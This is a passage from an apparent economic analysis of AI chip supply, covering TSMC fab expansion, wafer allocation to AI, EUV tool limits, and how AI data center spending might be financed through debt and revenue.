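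TSMC can build faster when demand is urgent. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later, according to 张. However, TSMC already has a large site there and may have begun preparations before the announcement.

A company can also put up the building before it decides to buy the tools. Having the building ready would save roughly a year in Taiwan and 20 months in Arizona. The building is only about a quarter of the cost of a fab, so if demand disappoints, the company will have spent far less than it would have on a fully equipped fab.

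### Why doubling capex doesn't double capacity

A simple equation shows how investment turns into capacity:

capacity next year = surviving capacity + past investment ÷ unit cost

Surviving capacity is this year's capacity minus what the company retires. Past investment is money the company spent on expansion long enough ago for the new tools to be running. The unit cost is the cost per monthly wafer start.

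Suppose a chipmaker can start 300,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and retires 5 percent of its capacity each year. It spends $30 billion a year on expansion, which adds 50,000 monthly wafer starts at $600,000 each. From 2027 it doubles its spending to $60 billion a year. In the last column, the extra demand for tools and builders raises the cost per monthly start by 10 percent a year.

| End of year | Capex stays at $30 billion | Capex doubles, no delay | Capex doubles, two-year delay | Two-year delay and rising costs |
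|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 2027 | 335,000 | 385,000 | 335,000 | 335,000 |
| 2028 | 368,000 | 466,000 | 368,000 | 368,000 |
| 2029 | 400,000 | 542,000 | 450,000 | 441,000 |
| 2030 | 430,000 | 615,000 | 527,000 | 501,000 |

With a two-year delay, the company has spent an extra $60 billion by the end of 2028 without gaining any wafer capacity. By the end of 2030, its capacity is 23 percent higher than it would have been at the old budget, or 17 percent higher if costs rise. Without the delay, it would be 43 percent higher. By then the company has spent an extra $120 billion, but half of that is in unfinished fabs.

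The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much capacity TSMC's larger budgets will add. Its capex in 2026 will be 2.1 times the 2024 figure. If the delay is two years and unit costs don't change, TSMC will add 2.1 times as much capacity in 2028 as in 2026. If each monthly wafer start costs 40 percent more, the difference IBS estimated between 3 nm and 2 nm, it will add only 1.5 times as much.

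The delay between spending and the start of production is probably less than two years for the average dollar. Tools make up most of the cost, and in Taiwan they arrive during roughly the last year before production. TSMC therefore spends the average dollar about a year before a Taiwanese fab starts production, but reaching full output then takes another year or two. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, represents this kind of friction as an adjustment cost.

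### TSMC's present pace

TSMC builds its largest sites in phases, each roughly the size of an ordinary fab. According to Tom's Hardware, it has been building or converting nine phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that nearly 20 TSMC factories were under construction in October, and that the company plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years. If nearly 20 projects are under way and nine are completed each year, each project takes about two years, which is at the fast end of Wei's range. This comparison is rough because some of the nine phases are conversions.

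The fastest growth will be at 2 nm. TSMC is starting production in five phases within the first year, and expects 45 percent more capacity than 3 nm had at the same stage. Tom's Hardware estimates this at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. TSMC then plans to increase the capacity of 2 nm and the closely related A16 process by 70 percent a year through 2028. Growth at that rate from 90,000 would give about 153,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 260,000 at the end of 2028.

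In October, Wei said that yearly 2 nm capacity would more than double in 2027. This may not be faster than the earlier plan, because the 2026 total includes the first months of the ramp, when monthly capacity is low. If monthly capacity rose from 20,000 to 90,000 during 2026 and to 153,000 during 2027, the yearly total would grow by about 120 percent in 2027.

The 70 percent plan is affordable only if most of the new capacity is in Taiwan. Adding 107,000 monthly wafer starts in 2028 would cost about $60 billion at the IBS price, but $86 billion to $187 billion at recent American prices. Analysts expect TSMC's total capital spending to be $75 billion to $90 billion in 2027. Most of the 2 nm phases are in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan, which is consistent with the lower cost.

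TSMC is also adding 3 nm capacity, which is unusual for a process in its fourth year of production. Wei said in October that the company normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its target, but was making an exception because of demand. Combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity is growing by 25 percent a year from 2022 through 2027. Some of the 3 nm growth comes from converting 5 nm lines, which is relatively cheap because 3 nm reuses 85 to 90 percent of the tools. But conversion reduces 5 nm output.

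In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it arranges tool deliveries well in advance. By October, its chief financial officer was calling equipment supply tight. Wei said then that the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he could not tell whether it would narrow because customers kept raising their forecasts. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* had concluded in April that supply would probably stay tight for three years.

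### Better chips, more wafers or a larger share

Computing power is growing much faster than fab capacity. In October 2026 Juniewicz and You at Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Their data did not yet include sales of Nvidia's Rubin.

TSMC's figures allow an estimate of where the growth came from. The company expects to ship 11 times as many wafers for AI processors in 2026 as in 2022, an increase of 82 percent a year. Its 3 nm and 5 nm capacity grew by only 25 percent a year, so most of the extra AI wafers came from a larger share of that capacity going to AI. The rest of the 2.5-fold growth must come from more computing power per wafer. Because the three factors multiply, the last column uses logarithms to divide the growth among them.

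| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More 3 nm and 5 nm capacity | 1.25 | 24% |
| Larger share of wafers for AI | 1.46 | 41% |
| More computing power per wafer | 1.37 | 35% |
| All computing power sold | 2.5 | 100% |

The split is approximate because TSMC's figures start in 2022 and Epoch AI's growth rate in 2024, and because the capacity figure leaves out the 7 nm wafers used for some AI processors in 2022. Shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, show a similar split. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 65 percent more of these chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled. More chips account for about 70 percent of that growth and better chips for 30 percent.

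AI's share of wafers cannot rise forever. If it stopped rising and the other two factors stayed the same, computing power sold would grow about 1.7-fold a year. Rising 2 nm production should increase that growth. TSMC's plans, combined with Epoch AI's estimate of 2025 wafer output, imply that its capacity at 5 nm and below will grow by about 40 percent in 2027, which would raise annual growth to 1.9-fold.

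### How much capacity is left to shift

Reallocating existing capacity is much faster than building more. A fab can process phone chips one month and AI processors the next with the same tools, as long as the customer has a finished design for that process.

Somala at Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the logic chips made at 3 to 5 nm. Somala converted estimated chip sales into wafers using chip sizes and yields, then compared the result with a world supply of 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers. The estimates suggest that packaging and memory limited AI chip production in 2025, while plenty of logic capacity could have been shifted to AI chips.

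Dylan Patel said in the same month that no more capacity could be taken from phones and PCs. Nvidia had already become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix.

TSMC's 2026 revenue supports part of each view. The table combines the October results with the 2025 shares from BitcoinMiningStock's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. High-performance computing also includes processors for PCs and ordinary servers.

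| TSMC revenue | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $18.9 billion (57%) | $31.8 billion (68%) | +$12.9 billion |
| Smartphones | $9.9 billion (30%) | $9.8 billion (21%) | –$0.1 billion |
| Everything else | $4.3 billion (13%) | $5.1 billion (11%) | +$0.8 billion |

High-performance computing accounted for 95 percent of the growth, while phone revenue hardly changed. Phone makers may have received fewer wafers for the same money, but AI has gained share mostly by taking new capacity. If TSMC gave all of its phone capacity to high-performance computing, that category would get a one-time increase of about 31 percent, equal to about five months of growth at the rate AI wafer shipments have been growing.

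AI's share of the wafers within high-performance computing is less clear. Multiplying Epoch AI's 12 percent by the 1.46 in the earlier table gives about 18 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2026. Patel's forecast in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* implies a much higher share. Patel expects 30 gigawatts of AI computing to be added in 2026 and 50 in 2027. At the 61,000 logic wafers per gigawatt that Patel calculated for Rubin, those additions would take 42 to 46 percent of the world's 3 to 5 nm wafers in 2026 and 56 to 61 percent in 2027, if supply grows by 25 percent a year.

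Much of the difference is probably because Patel's wafer count seems to include other chips in an AI system, while Epoch AI counts only the AI processors. If the higher estimate is right, AI's share can double only about once more from its 2026 level. The lower estimate leaves room for two doublings, but AI systems also need more of the other chips. TSMC says that AI agents are increasing demand for central processors, so moving capacity from central processors to AI processors would create a new shortage.

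TSMC also has commercial reasons not to devote all its capacity to AI chips. According to Patel, it prefers making Amazon's central processors to making Amazon's AI chips because it expects demand for the processors to be steadier. Patel says that when Google asked for more wafers in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10 percent more for 2026.

AI already uses over 90 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity, so there is almost none left to reallocate. Growth has to come from new plants, but these are simpler than fabs. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity was 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. TSMC also converted a former LCD factory in Tainan, which Tom's Hardware expects to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026. Memory makers can still switch ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but this leaves less memory for phones and PCs.

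### Could 7 nm fabs help?

In the March interview, the host suggested making AI chips in older fabs. He argued that a 7 nm chip might do half as much computing for the same area, but that the world has a lot of 7 nm capacity, perhaps enough for another 50 or 100 gigawatts.

Dylan Patel agreed that this could happen if computing power became valuable enough, but considered it unlikely on a large scale. Modern AI models run on many chips at once. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between neighboring chips at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that speed. Older chips hold fewer transistors, so a model has to be spread over more chips and loses more time to communication.

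As evidence, Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as its predecessor, Hopper. But Nvidia makes both on nearly the same process, so better design must account for most of that gain. Some of those design improvements would also work on a new 7 nm chip, though Patel says others would not.

The larger problem is that TSMC makes too few 7 nm wafers. The 7 nm process brought in 10 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.9 billion. At an assumed $10,000 a wafer, that is about 130,000 wafers a month. Even if TSMC used all of them for AI and each was worth half a 3 nm wafer, they would supply the equivalent of only 13 gigawatts a year. At that rate, it would take almost four years to reach 50 gigawatts, the host's lower figure.

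Those chips would also need about twice as many packages for the same computing power, which would worsen the packaging shortage. TSMC already uses some of its older equipment to get more wafers from its newer processes, by sharing capacity among its 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm lines.

### Would $10 billion for Zeiss produce more EUV tools?

EUV output depends on the mirrors that Zeiss makes, and the two speakers disagreed in their second 2026 interview about how far money could speed up production.

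The host thought it implausible that mirrors would hold back an industry with so much to gain. If the leading AI companies earned hundreds of billions of dollars a year, they could easily spend $10 billion to relieve a bottleneck. He had argued in March that companies usually find a way around such limits. When the electric grid could not supply data centers fast enough, for example, they installed gas turbines on site.

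Dylan Patel accepted that $10 billion would change how much Zeiss could make, but doubted that anyone would provide it in 2026, 2027 or 2028. He said AI companies had no spare cash because AI capex would be about $2 trillion in 2027, far more than their own revenue. Every other supplier of EUV parts would need similar help, and mirrors take time to make. Orders from AI companies affect the suppliers furthest up the supply chain only after a long delay. Patel still expected ASML to make about 100 tools in 2030.

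The gains from a larger mirror supply would go mostly to companies other than Zeiss. Ten more EUV tools a year would bring ASML and its suppliers a combined $2.4 billion to $3.0 billion. At 3.5 tools per gigawatt, they could make the chips for almost three more gigawatts each year. Each year's chips, together with their data centers, would rent for $29 billion to $43 billion annually. Zeiss therefore has little reason to spend $10 billion on its own, but companies further down the supply chain have a strong reason to fund the expansion. An AI company that paid Zeiss would also help its rivals, because ASML would sell the extra tools to chipmakers that serve all of them. That company would need a contract giving it first claim on the resulting wafers.

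The timing supports Patel's view. If Zeiss received the money in early 2027 and a mirror plant took as long to build as a European fab, the plant would open in late 2029. Zeiss would then have to make the mirrors, ASML build the tools, and chipmakers install them, so the extra chips would probably arrive in 2031 or later. More shifts and fewer rejected mirrors at the existing plants could raise mirror output sooner.

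ASML's plans support the host's view, at least on a smaller scale. ASML may make 110 standard tools in 2028, and it would need no such payment from AI companies to do so, provided that Zeiss can keep up. Neither argument provides much evidence about whether ASML could increase production from 110 tools to several hundred.

### Epoch AI's 2024 projection

In 2024 Epoch AI projected how much computing power the chip industry could supply by 2030. It expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit AI chip production, and expected leading-edge wafer output to grow slowly but still be sufficient. Supply has since grown faster than Epoch assumed in its central case.

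| Quantity | 2024 projection or assumption | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip output | +30–100% a year | AI wafers +82% a year, 2022–2026 |
| Leading-edge wafer output | +5–20% a year | 3 nm and 5 nm capacity +25% a year, 2022–2027, plus 2 nm |
| CoWoS capacity | +60% a year through 2026 (TSMC's plan) | about +87% in 2025 |
| AI's share of leading-edge wafers | about 20% | about 12% in 2025 |

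The wafer forecast was low because chipmakers invested more than Epoch AI assumed. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew by 15 percent a year and its wafer capacity by 8 percent. Epoch AI calculated from this record that spending growth of 50 percent a year would raise capacity by about 27 percent a year. TSMC's capital spending then grew by 44 percent a year from 2024 to 2026. The calculation looks reasonable so far, though much of that spending has yet to produce wafers.

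Epoch AI correctly predicted that packaging and memory would limit chip production before logic did. It also expected power to limit AI training before chip production did, but by 2026 the cloud companies were waiting for TSMC's chips rather than for power.

Epoch AI's central projection was that by 2030 there would be enough chips for a training run on the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 processors, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to have more than 5 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,700 watts per H100, 5 gigawatts would power about 2.9 million H100s. If all the chips were the newest ones, which do three to five times as much computing per watt as the H100, and 60 percent of them went to research and training, each company would have the equivalent of 5 million to 9 million H100s for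 that work.

Reaching 100 million by the end of 2030 would then require growth of 1.8- to 2.1-fold a year, which is slower than the recent 2.5-fold growth in computing power sold. If AI's share of wafers stopped rising, total supply would grow about that fast or slightly slower than the required rate. The two companies could still outgrow total supply by taking a larger share of it, as Patel expects them to do in 2027.

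## How large an expansion the world economy could finance

The fabs to make 100 gigawatts of AI chips a year would cost about a third of one percent of one year's world output. Filling data centers with those chips would cost about 4 percent, and that cost would recur every year. Chipmakers' customers are therefore likely to run short of money before chipmakers do. That would still limit fab construction, because chipmakers would have little reason to build fabs for chips their customers couldn't afford to install.

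### Three levels of chip output

Patel expects AI chip output to rise from about 30 gigawatts in 2026 to 50 in 2027 and 90 to 100 in 2029. A third scenario, 200 gigawatts, is the ceiling he derived from the number of EUV tools that chipmakers might own in 2030. At $6 billion of fab capex for each extra gigawatt of yearly output, and $50 billion to equip each gigawatt of data centers, the sums for 100 gigawatts are:

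fab capex = $6 billion × (100 − 30) = $420 billion, once

data center capex = $50 billion × 100 = $5 trillion, every year

The table gives each sum as a share of 2026 world output, $126.3 trillion.

| Chip output per year | Fab capex, once | Share of one year's output | Data center capex, every year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gigawatts | $120 billion | 0.10% | $2.5 trillion | 2.0% |
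| 100 gigawatts | $420 billion | 0.33% | $5 trillion | 4.0% |
| 200 gigawatts | $1.02 trillion | 0.81% | $10 trillion | 7.9% |

Both unit costs could be well off. The next table repeats the calculation with a low and a high figure for each.

| Unit cost per gigawatt | 50 gigawatts | 100 gigawatts | 200 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabs at $4 billion | 0.06% | 0.22% | 0.54% |
| Fabs at $14 billion (recent American prices) | 0.22% | 0.78% | 1.9% |
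| Servers and networking at $35 billion | 1.4% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Servers, buildings and power at $70–100 billion | 2.8–4.0% | 5.5–7.9% | 11–16% |

The last row comes from Patel's estimate that adding 100 gigawatts a year would cost $7 trillion to $10 trillion, including buildings and power plants. Much of the extra cost comes from growth. If the industry installs 100 gigawatts this year and plans 150 for next year, it has to pay this year for the buildings that will hold the 150 and order turbines for the year after that. Data center buildings last 15 to 20 years and power plants about 30, so if output leveled off, new chips could go into old buildings and the yearly cost would fall back toward the cost of the servers.

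Fab construction looks affordable in every scenario. Spending $420 billion over four years comes to $105 billion a year, or 0.08 percent of world output. That would be a large increase for the chip industry, whose total capital spending in 2026 is $240 billion to $290 billion, although some of that already pays for AI capacity. Even the 200-gigawatt case would only roughly double the industry's capital spending.

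Spending $5 trillion a year on data centers would be one and a half times the world's energy investment in 2025 and about a sixth of all investment worldwide. The host of Patel's interview calculated that $10 trillion a year would equal a quarter to a third of the American economy, but that assumes all the data centers are in the United States. Patel says about 70 percent of new AI capacity now goes there. At that share, the American part of $7 trillion to $10 trillion in yearly worldwide spending would equal 15 to 21 percent of American output.

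If the world spent 2.8 percent of its output on AI, the same share it spends on energy, it could buy 70 gigawatts of servers a year, or 35 to 50 gigawatts if the money also had to cover buildings and power. On these costs, 50 gigawatts a year seems within reach, while 100 would need an investment boom with few precedents. Building 200 a year would probably require the economy to grow much faster than it does now. If AI raised world growth to 10 percent a year, for example, output in 2030 would be about $185 trillion, and spending of $10 trillion would be 5.4 percent of it.

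### The $11 trillion estimate

In July 2026, Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) that AI capex, including data centers, would total about $11.1 trillion from 2024 to 2029. Patel said later that year that about $6 trillion would come from companies' own cash and $5 trillion from borrowing. The July article instead expects more than $7 trillion of debt to be outstanding by 2029, which would make AI the second-largest US market for loans secured on assets, after mortgages. The two debt figures are hard to reconcile, because repayments should make the debt outstanding smaller than the total borrowed. Under either figure, debt would pay for close to half of the expansion or more.

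The $11 trillion total looks low beside Patel's own forecast of chip output, which adds up to about 245 gigawatts from 2026 to 2029. If companies spent $0.6 trillion to $0.7 trillion in 2024 and 2025, about $10.4 trillion remains for those four years, or $43 billion per gigawatt. That would not cover the servers, at $50 billion per gigawatt, let alone the buildings and power plants. Either a gigawatt will cost less than Patel says, or $11 trillion will not pay for all the capacity he forecasts.

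Goldman Sachs projects $7.6 trillion of spending on data centers, power and computing over five years, according to investingLive's *AI infrastructure spend on track to rival world's largest economies, Goldman says* (2026). That averages $1.5 trillion a year, below the SemiAnalysis estimate of $2.6 trillion a year for 2026 to 2029.

The hyperscalers now have to borrow because they have used up their spare cash. For several years they could pay for data centers out of profits, and Google and Meta freed up more money by ending share buybacks. Patel says that most hyperscalers now spend everything they earn on capex and borrow to spend more.

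So far, lenders have mostly wanted deals in which a smaller cloud company borrows to buy chips and rents them to a hyperscaler for five years under a take-or-pay contract. The lender is in effect lending to the hyperscaler. CoreWeave, one of these smaller companies, paid 5.9 percent on a loan backed by Meta, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10 percent. Nishball and colleagues calculate that a rise in borrowing costs from 5.6 to 10 percent would cut a smaller cloud company's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8 to 5.4 percent.

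Hyperscalers cannot guarantee trillions of dollars of other companies' loans, so Nvidia has started to offer its own guarantees. It promises to rent a cloud company's chips at a set price for six years if nobody else will, and in return takes part of any revenue above that price. In one illustration, the guaranteed price averages $2.36 per chip per hour, while customers pay about $4.00 on a six-year contract. At the guaranteed price, the cloud company would break even or make a small loss, but it could still repay the bank. Banks lend 70 to 80 percent of a project's cost if its cash flow is at least 1.3 times the loan payments.

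These guarantees bring in new lenders, but they also concentrate the risk. If demand for AI collapsed, Nvidia would lose chip sales and have to pay for unwanted computing at the same time.

Nishball and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded in mid-2026 that financing had become one of the main obstacles to expansion, as data center space had been in 2025 and chip production in early 2026. SemiAnalysis has some interest in that conclusion because it sells data and advice to lenders in this market. The conclusion also applies mainly to the smaller cloud companies. TSMC still could not meet demand in October, so enough buyers had money for every chip it could make.

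### Interest rates and crowding out

When some borrowers want to borrow much more than before, lenders can charge everyone higher interest rates. Other borrowers then give up some of their plans, which economists call crowding out. The size of the effect depends on how much AI companies borrow relative to what the world saves.

Spending $5 trillion over about four years would take $1.25 trillion a year, or roughly 4 percent of the more than $30 trillion that the world saves and invests annually. That could raise interest rates noticeably without severely disrupting the economy. If companies spent $7 trillion to $10 trillion a year and borrowed half of it, their borrowing would absorb 11 to 16 percent of the world's saving, and the effect could be severe.

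Patel guessed that Meta, which has recently borrowed at 5 to 6 percent, might pay 8 percent by 2029, but stressed that this was only a guess. AI companies could afford such an increase better than most borrowers. If a company borrows 75 percent of the $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity, an extra 2.5 percentage points adds about $0.9 billion a year in interest, compared with $10 billion to $15 billion a year in rent from that capacity. A household with a $400,000 mortgage would pay about $10,000 more in the first year, with no added income to cover it. Higher rates would discourage home buyers, phone companies and makers of consumer goods well before they discouraged builders of AI data centers. Banks would suffer too, because the interest they pay usually rises faster than the interest they collect on old loans.

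Governments also compete for the same savings. The host of the interview estimated that the US government spends about 20 percent of its tax revenue on interest. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates would bring that to 25 percent over five years, and a rise of five points would bring it above 40 percent, before counting new borrowing. He thought the United States could cope by taxing data centers, but expected poor countries with large short-term debts, such as Pakistan and Nigeria, to default. He cited the early 1980s, when the US central bank raised interest rates sharply to stop inflation and about 40 countries defaulted over the following decade.

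The comparison with the 1980s fits the poorest borrowers, who would face higher rates without earning much from AI. It fits the world as a whole less well, because that decade's high rates came with a deep recession, whereas rates that rose because AI was profitable would come with higher incomes in countries that build or supply data centers. Some people would also save more if rates were higher. The host's most extreme forecast, in which every country outside the AI supply chain defaults, depends on the world economy doubling roughly every year at some point in the 2030s.

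Stock prices could fall even if profits did not. An investor who can earn 8 percent on a creditworthy AI company's bonds will pay less for shares in a railway or a drugmaker whose profits arrive over 30 years. Patel pointed out that this also applies to AI companies' own shares.

The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that AI debt was adding to risks in the financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and the Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Nvidia's guarantees, for example, are circular because they help customers borrow money to buy Nvidia's chips. Borrowing $1.25 trillion a year would be about four times the 2026 bond figure, although that figure leaves out bank loans and smaller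 companies.

Investors had doubts too. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent on November 5 and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters listed worries about financing and the returns on AI spending among the causes.

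Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money by selling shares, and they can make lenders more cautious. They do little direct harm to TSMC, which pays for its fabs from profits. Fab construction could suffer later, if cloud companies cannot finance their next data centers and order fewer chips.

### When AI revenue could pay instead

AI companies would not need to borrow if their existing computers earned enough to pay for new ones. This is hardest while the industry is growing quickly, because the income from each gigawatt of existing computers has to cover a large part of the cost of a new gigawatt.

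Patel's forecasts imply that the world had about 50 gigawatts of AI computing at the end of 2025 and will have 200 at the end of 2028. The table divides the cost of each year's new servers, at $50 billion per gigawatt, by the average number of gigawatts in service that year. The last row assumes that production has leveled off at 100 gigawatts a year and that chips last five years.

| Year | Average gigawatts in service | Gigawatts added | Cost of new servers | Needed from each gigawatt in service |
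|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 105 | 50 | $2.5 trillion | $24 billion |
| 2028 | 165 | 70 | $3.5 trillion | $21 billion |
| 2029 | 248 | 95 | $4.75 trillion | $19 billion |
| Steady output | 500 | 100 | $5 trillion | $10 billion |

At the usual rent of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, computing power would bring in $1.7 trillion to $2.5 trillion in 2028. That is about 50 to 70 percent of the cost of the new servers, before paying for electricity, staff and buildings. If output held steady, the same rents would cover the servers and leave up to $5 billion per gigawatt for other costs. Borrowing on this scale would therefore mainly pay for growth, and less would be needed if growth slowed.

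Renting 500 gigawatts of AI computing would cost customers $5 trillion to $7.5 trillion a year, or 4 to 6 percent of 2026 world output. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), so this spending would equal a tenth or more of all pay. Spending that much is plausible if AI does a good share of office work, but very hard to justify if AI only helps people do that work.

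The leading AI companies earn more from their computers than the usual rent. If Patel's forecast of $70 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt by the end of 2027 counts only the 40 percent of computers that serve customers, the companies would earn $28 billion to $32 billion per gigawatt across all their computers. They could then pay for much of their own growth. But Patel also expects them to shift computing power from customers to research, because a better model may be worth more than this year's sales. That shift would reduce their revenue and increase how much they need to borrow.

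Carpinelli and colleagues are more optimistic about revenue. Using 2025 data center prices and usage, they calculated that sales from new AI data centers could soon add about as much to American GDP as the investment in them. They warned that companies have to replace the equipment after a short time, so a fall in demand would hurt quickly. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer how much the five largest American technology companies expect to earn from how much they spend. The five companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and will spend about twice that in 2026, and they risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match.

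### Spending caps in forecasts of AI

Forecasters have often simply assumed a funding limit. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines put spending on the largest training run (the computation that produces a new AI model) at $1 billion in 2025. It assumed that this spending would then double every two years until, in the early 2040s, it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

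The cap was based on past megaprojects. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year and NASA at 0.8 percent during the Apollo program. These precedents show what a government has been willing to spend on a project with no sales. They are weaker evidence of what companies would spend when they expect a profit and raise money around the world. World output is almost four times American output, so basing the cap on the world economy would allow about two more doublings, or about four more years of growth.

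AI capex of just over $1 trillion in 2026 is about 3 percent of American GDP. Cotra's cap of 1 percent applied only to a single training run, and those still cost much less. Patel says the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months, which would cost at most $500 million at the usual rent. Most of AI companies' spending goes to experiments, serving customers and equipment that will last for years.

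Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) models spending as rising toward a ceiling as a share of the economy, and growing faster once AI has visible economic effects. Davidson noted that heavy demand could raise chip prices, depending on how quickly chipmakers could expand, but had not analyzed the size of this effect.

### How GATE makes fast growth expensive

Epoch AI's economic model, *GATE*, has no fixed cap. An imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment so as to make people as well off as possible over time. Investment in computing gets more expensive the faster it grows, because of shortages and bottlenecks in the chip supply chain. Dividing the model's formula for total investment by what the same hardware would cost with no such bottlenecks gives:

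cost multiple = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g)

Here g is the computing power added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The timescale a is two years by default, roughly the time it takes to build a fab. The exponent χ (the Greek letter chi) determines how steeply costs rise, and Epoch AI uses values from 3 to 5, with a default of 4. If the stock grows by 25 percent in a year before any retirements, a × g is 0.5, and with the default exponent the multiple is:

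(1.5⁴ − 1) ÷ (4 × 0.5) = 2.03

The hardware therefore costs about twice its normal price. The table shows the multiple for other growth rates.

| Computing power added in a year | χ = 3 | χ = 4 | χ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 60% | 2.7 | 4.7 | 8.4 |
| 100% | 4.3 | 10 | 24 |

The exponent matters little when growth is slow but a great deal when it is fast, and it also affects how much a planner would want to spend. Suppose an additional unit of computing power is worth ten times its normal price, and the planner keeps buying until the last unit costs that much. With an exponent of 3, the stock grows by 108 percent a year and the planner spends 5.1 times the value of the existing stock. With an exponent of 4, growth is 58 percent and spending is 2.6 times the stock. With an exponent of 5, growth is 39 percent and spending is 1.7 times the stock,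 two-thirds less than with an exponent of 3. The effect would be somewhat different in the full model, because slower growth would also change what computing power is worth.

Events in 2026 suggest that the formula overstates the cost of fast growth, even with the low exponent. The world is adding about 30 gigawatts to a stock of about 50, an increase of 60 percent. At that rate the formula implies prices of 2.7 to 8.4 times normal, but AI capex comes to about $35 billion per gigawatt, below the usual estimate of $40 billion to $50 billion. The stock is growing even faster when measured in computing power, as in GATE, which widens the gap between implied and actual prices. The formula treats growth from better chips as equally hard to achieve as growth from more fabs, although the same fab can make better chips.

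Some of the shortage's effect may have taken the form of delays. TSMC charges less than the shortage would allow, so many buyers wait for chips instead of paying more. A formula that turns every bottleneck into a higher price does not account for these delays.

Despite these costs, GATE's planner would invest far more in AI than anyone does. Potlogea and Ho report that the best investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The figure is this high because the world pays $50 trillion for labor each year. If AI could eventually do all of that work, getting there a little sooner would be worth many trillions of dollars. The figure fell to about 15 percent of world output when they added uncertainty about how much work AI can do and assumed that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research.

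Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but admit they cannot fully explain the gap. Investors may fear regulation or high taxes, and may doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply. Epoch AI itself called it unrealistic that *GATE* immediately allocates a fifth of world output to AI, and advises users to rely on the model more for general patterns than for numbers.

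Another reason is that the planner never has to borrow. It can move a quarter of world output into data centers without persuading a bank to lend, paying a higher interest rate or going bankrupt if the investment fails. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, called some of its assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and recommended adding taxes and subsidies. He also pointed out that companies ignore the harm AI might do to others, so they could be investing too much from society's point of view. GATE gives a reason to think that very large investments could pay off, but it provides almost no evidence about how much money companies could raise.

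### The $7 trillion chip plan

In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was talking to investors about expanding the world's chipmaking capacity, a project that might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Many people in the chip industry thought the sum was absurd.

If fabs cost $6 billion per gigawatt of annual output, a budget of $5 trillion to $7 trillion for fabs alone would pay for enough of them to make 830 to 1,170 gigawatts of AI chips a year, about 28 to 39 times the output of 2026. Even at $14 billion per gigawatt, $7 trillion would buy capacity for 500 gigawatts a year. That capacity would require about 1,750 EUV tools, or 16 years of ASML's output at the 110 tools a year it may reach in 2028.

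Nobody has raised such a fund. Equipment sales imply that chipmakers worldwide will have spent only about $0.6 trillion to $0.7 trillion on all their factories from 2024 through 2026. OpenAI's best-known project since then, Stargate, is a $500 billion plan for data centers, and other companies pay for the factories that make OpenAI's chips.

If the $7 trillion was also meant to cover data centers and power plants, it no longer looks extreme, because it is less than two-thirds of what SemiAnalysis expects companies to spend on AI from 2024 to 2029. If the report described the plan correctly, the mistake was to direct the money to the part of the supply chain that can use the least of it.

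### The 2023 wafer forecast

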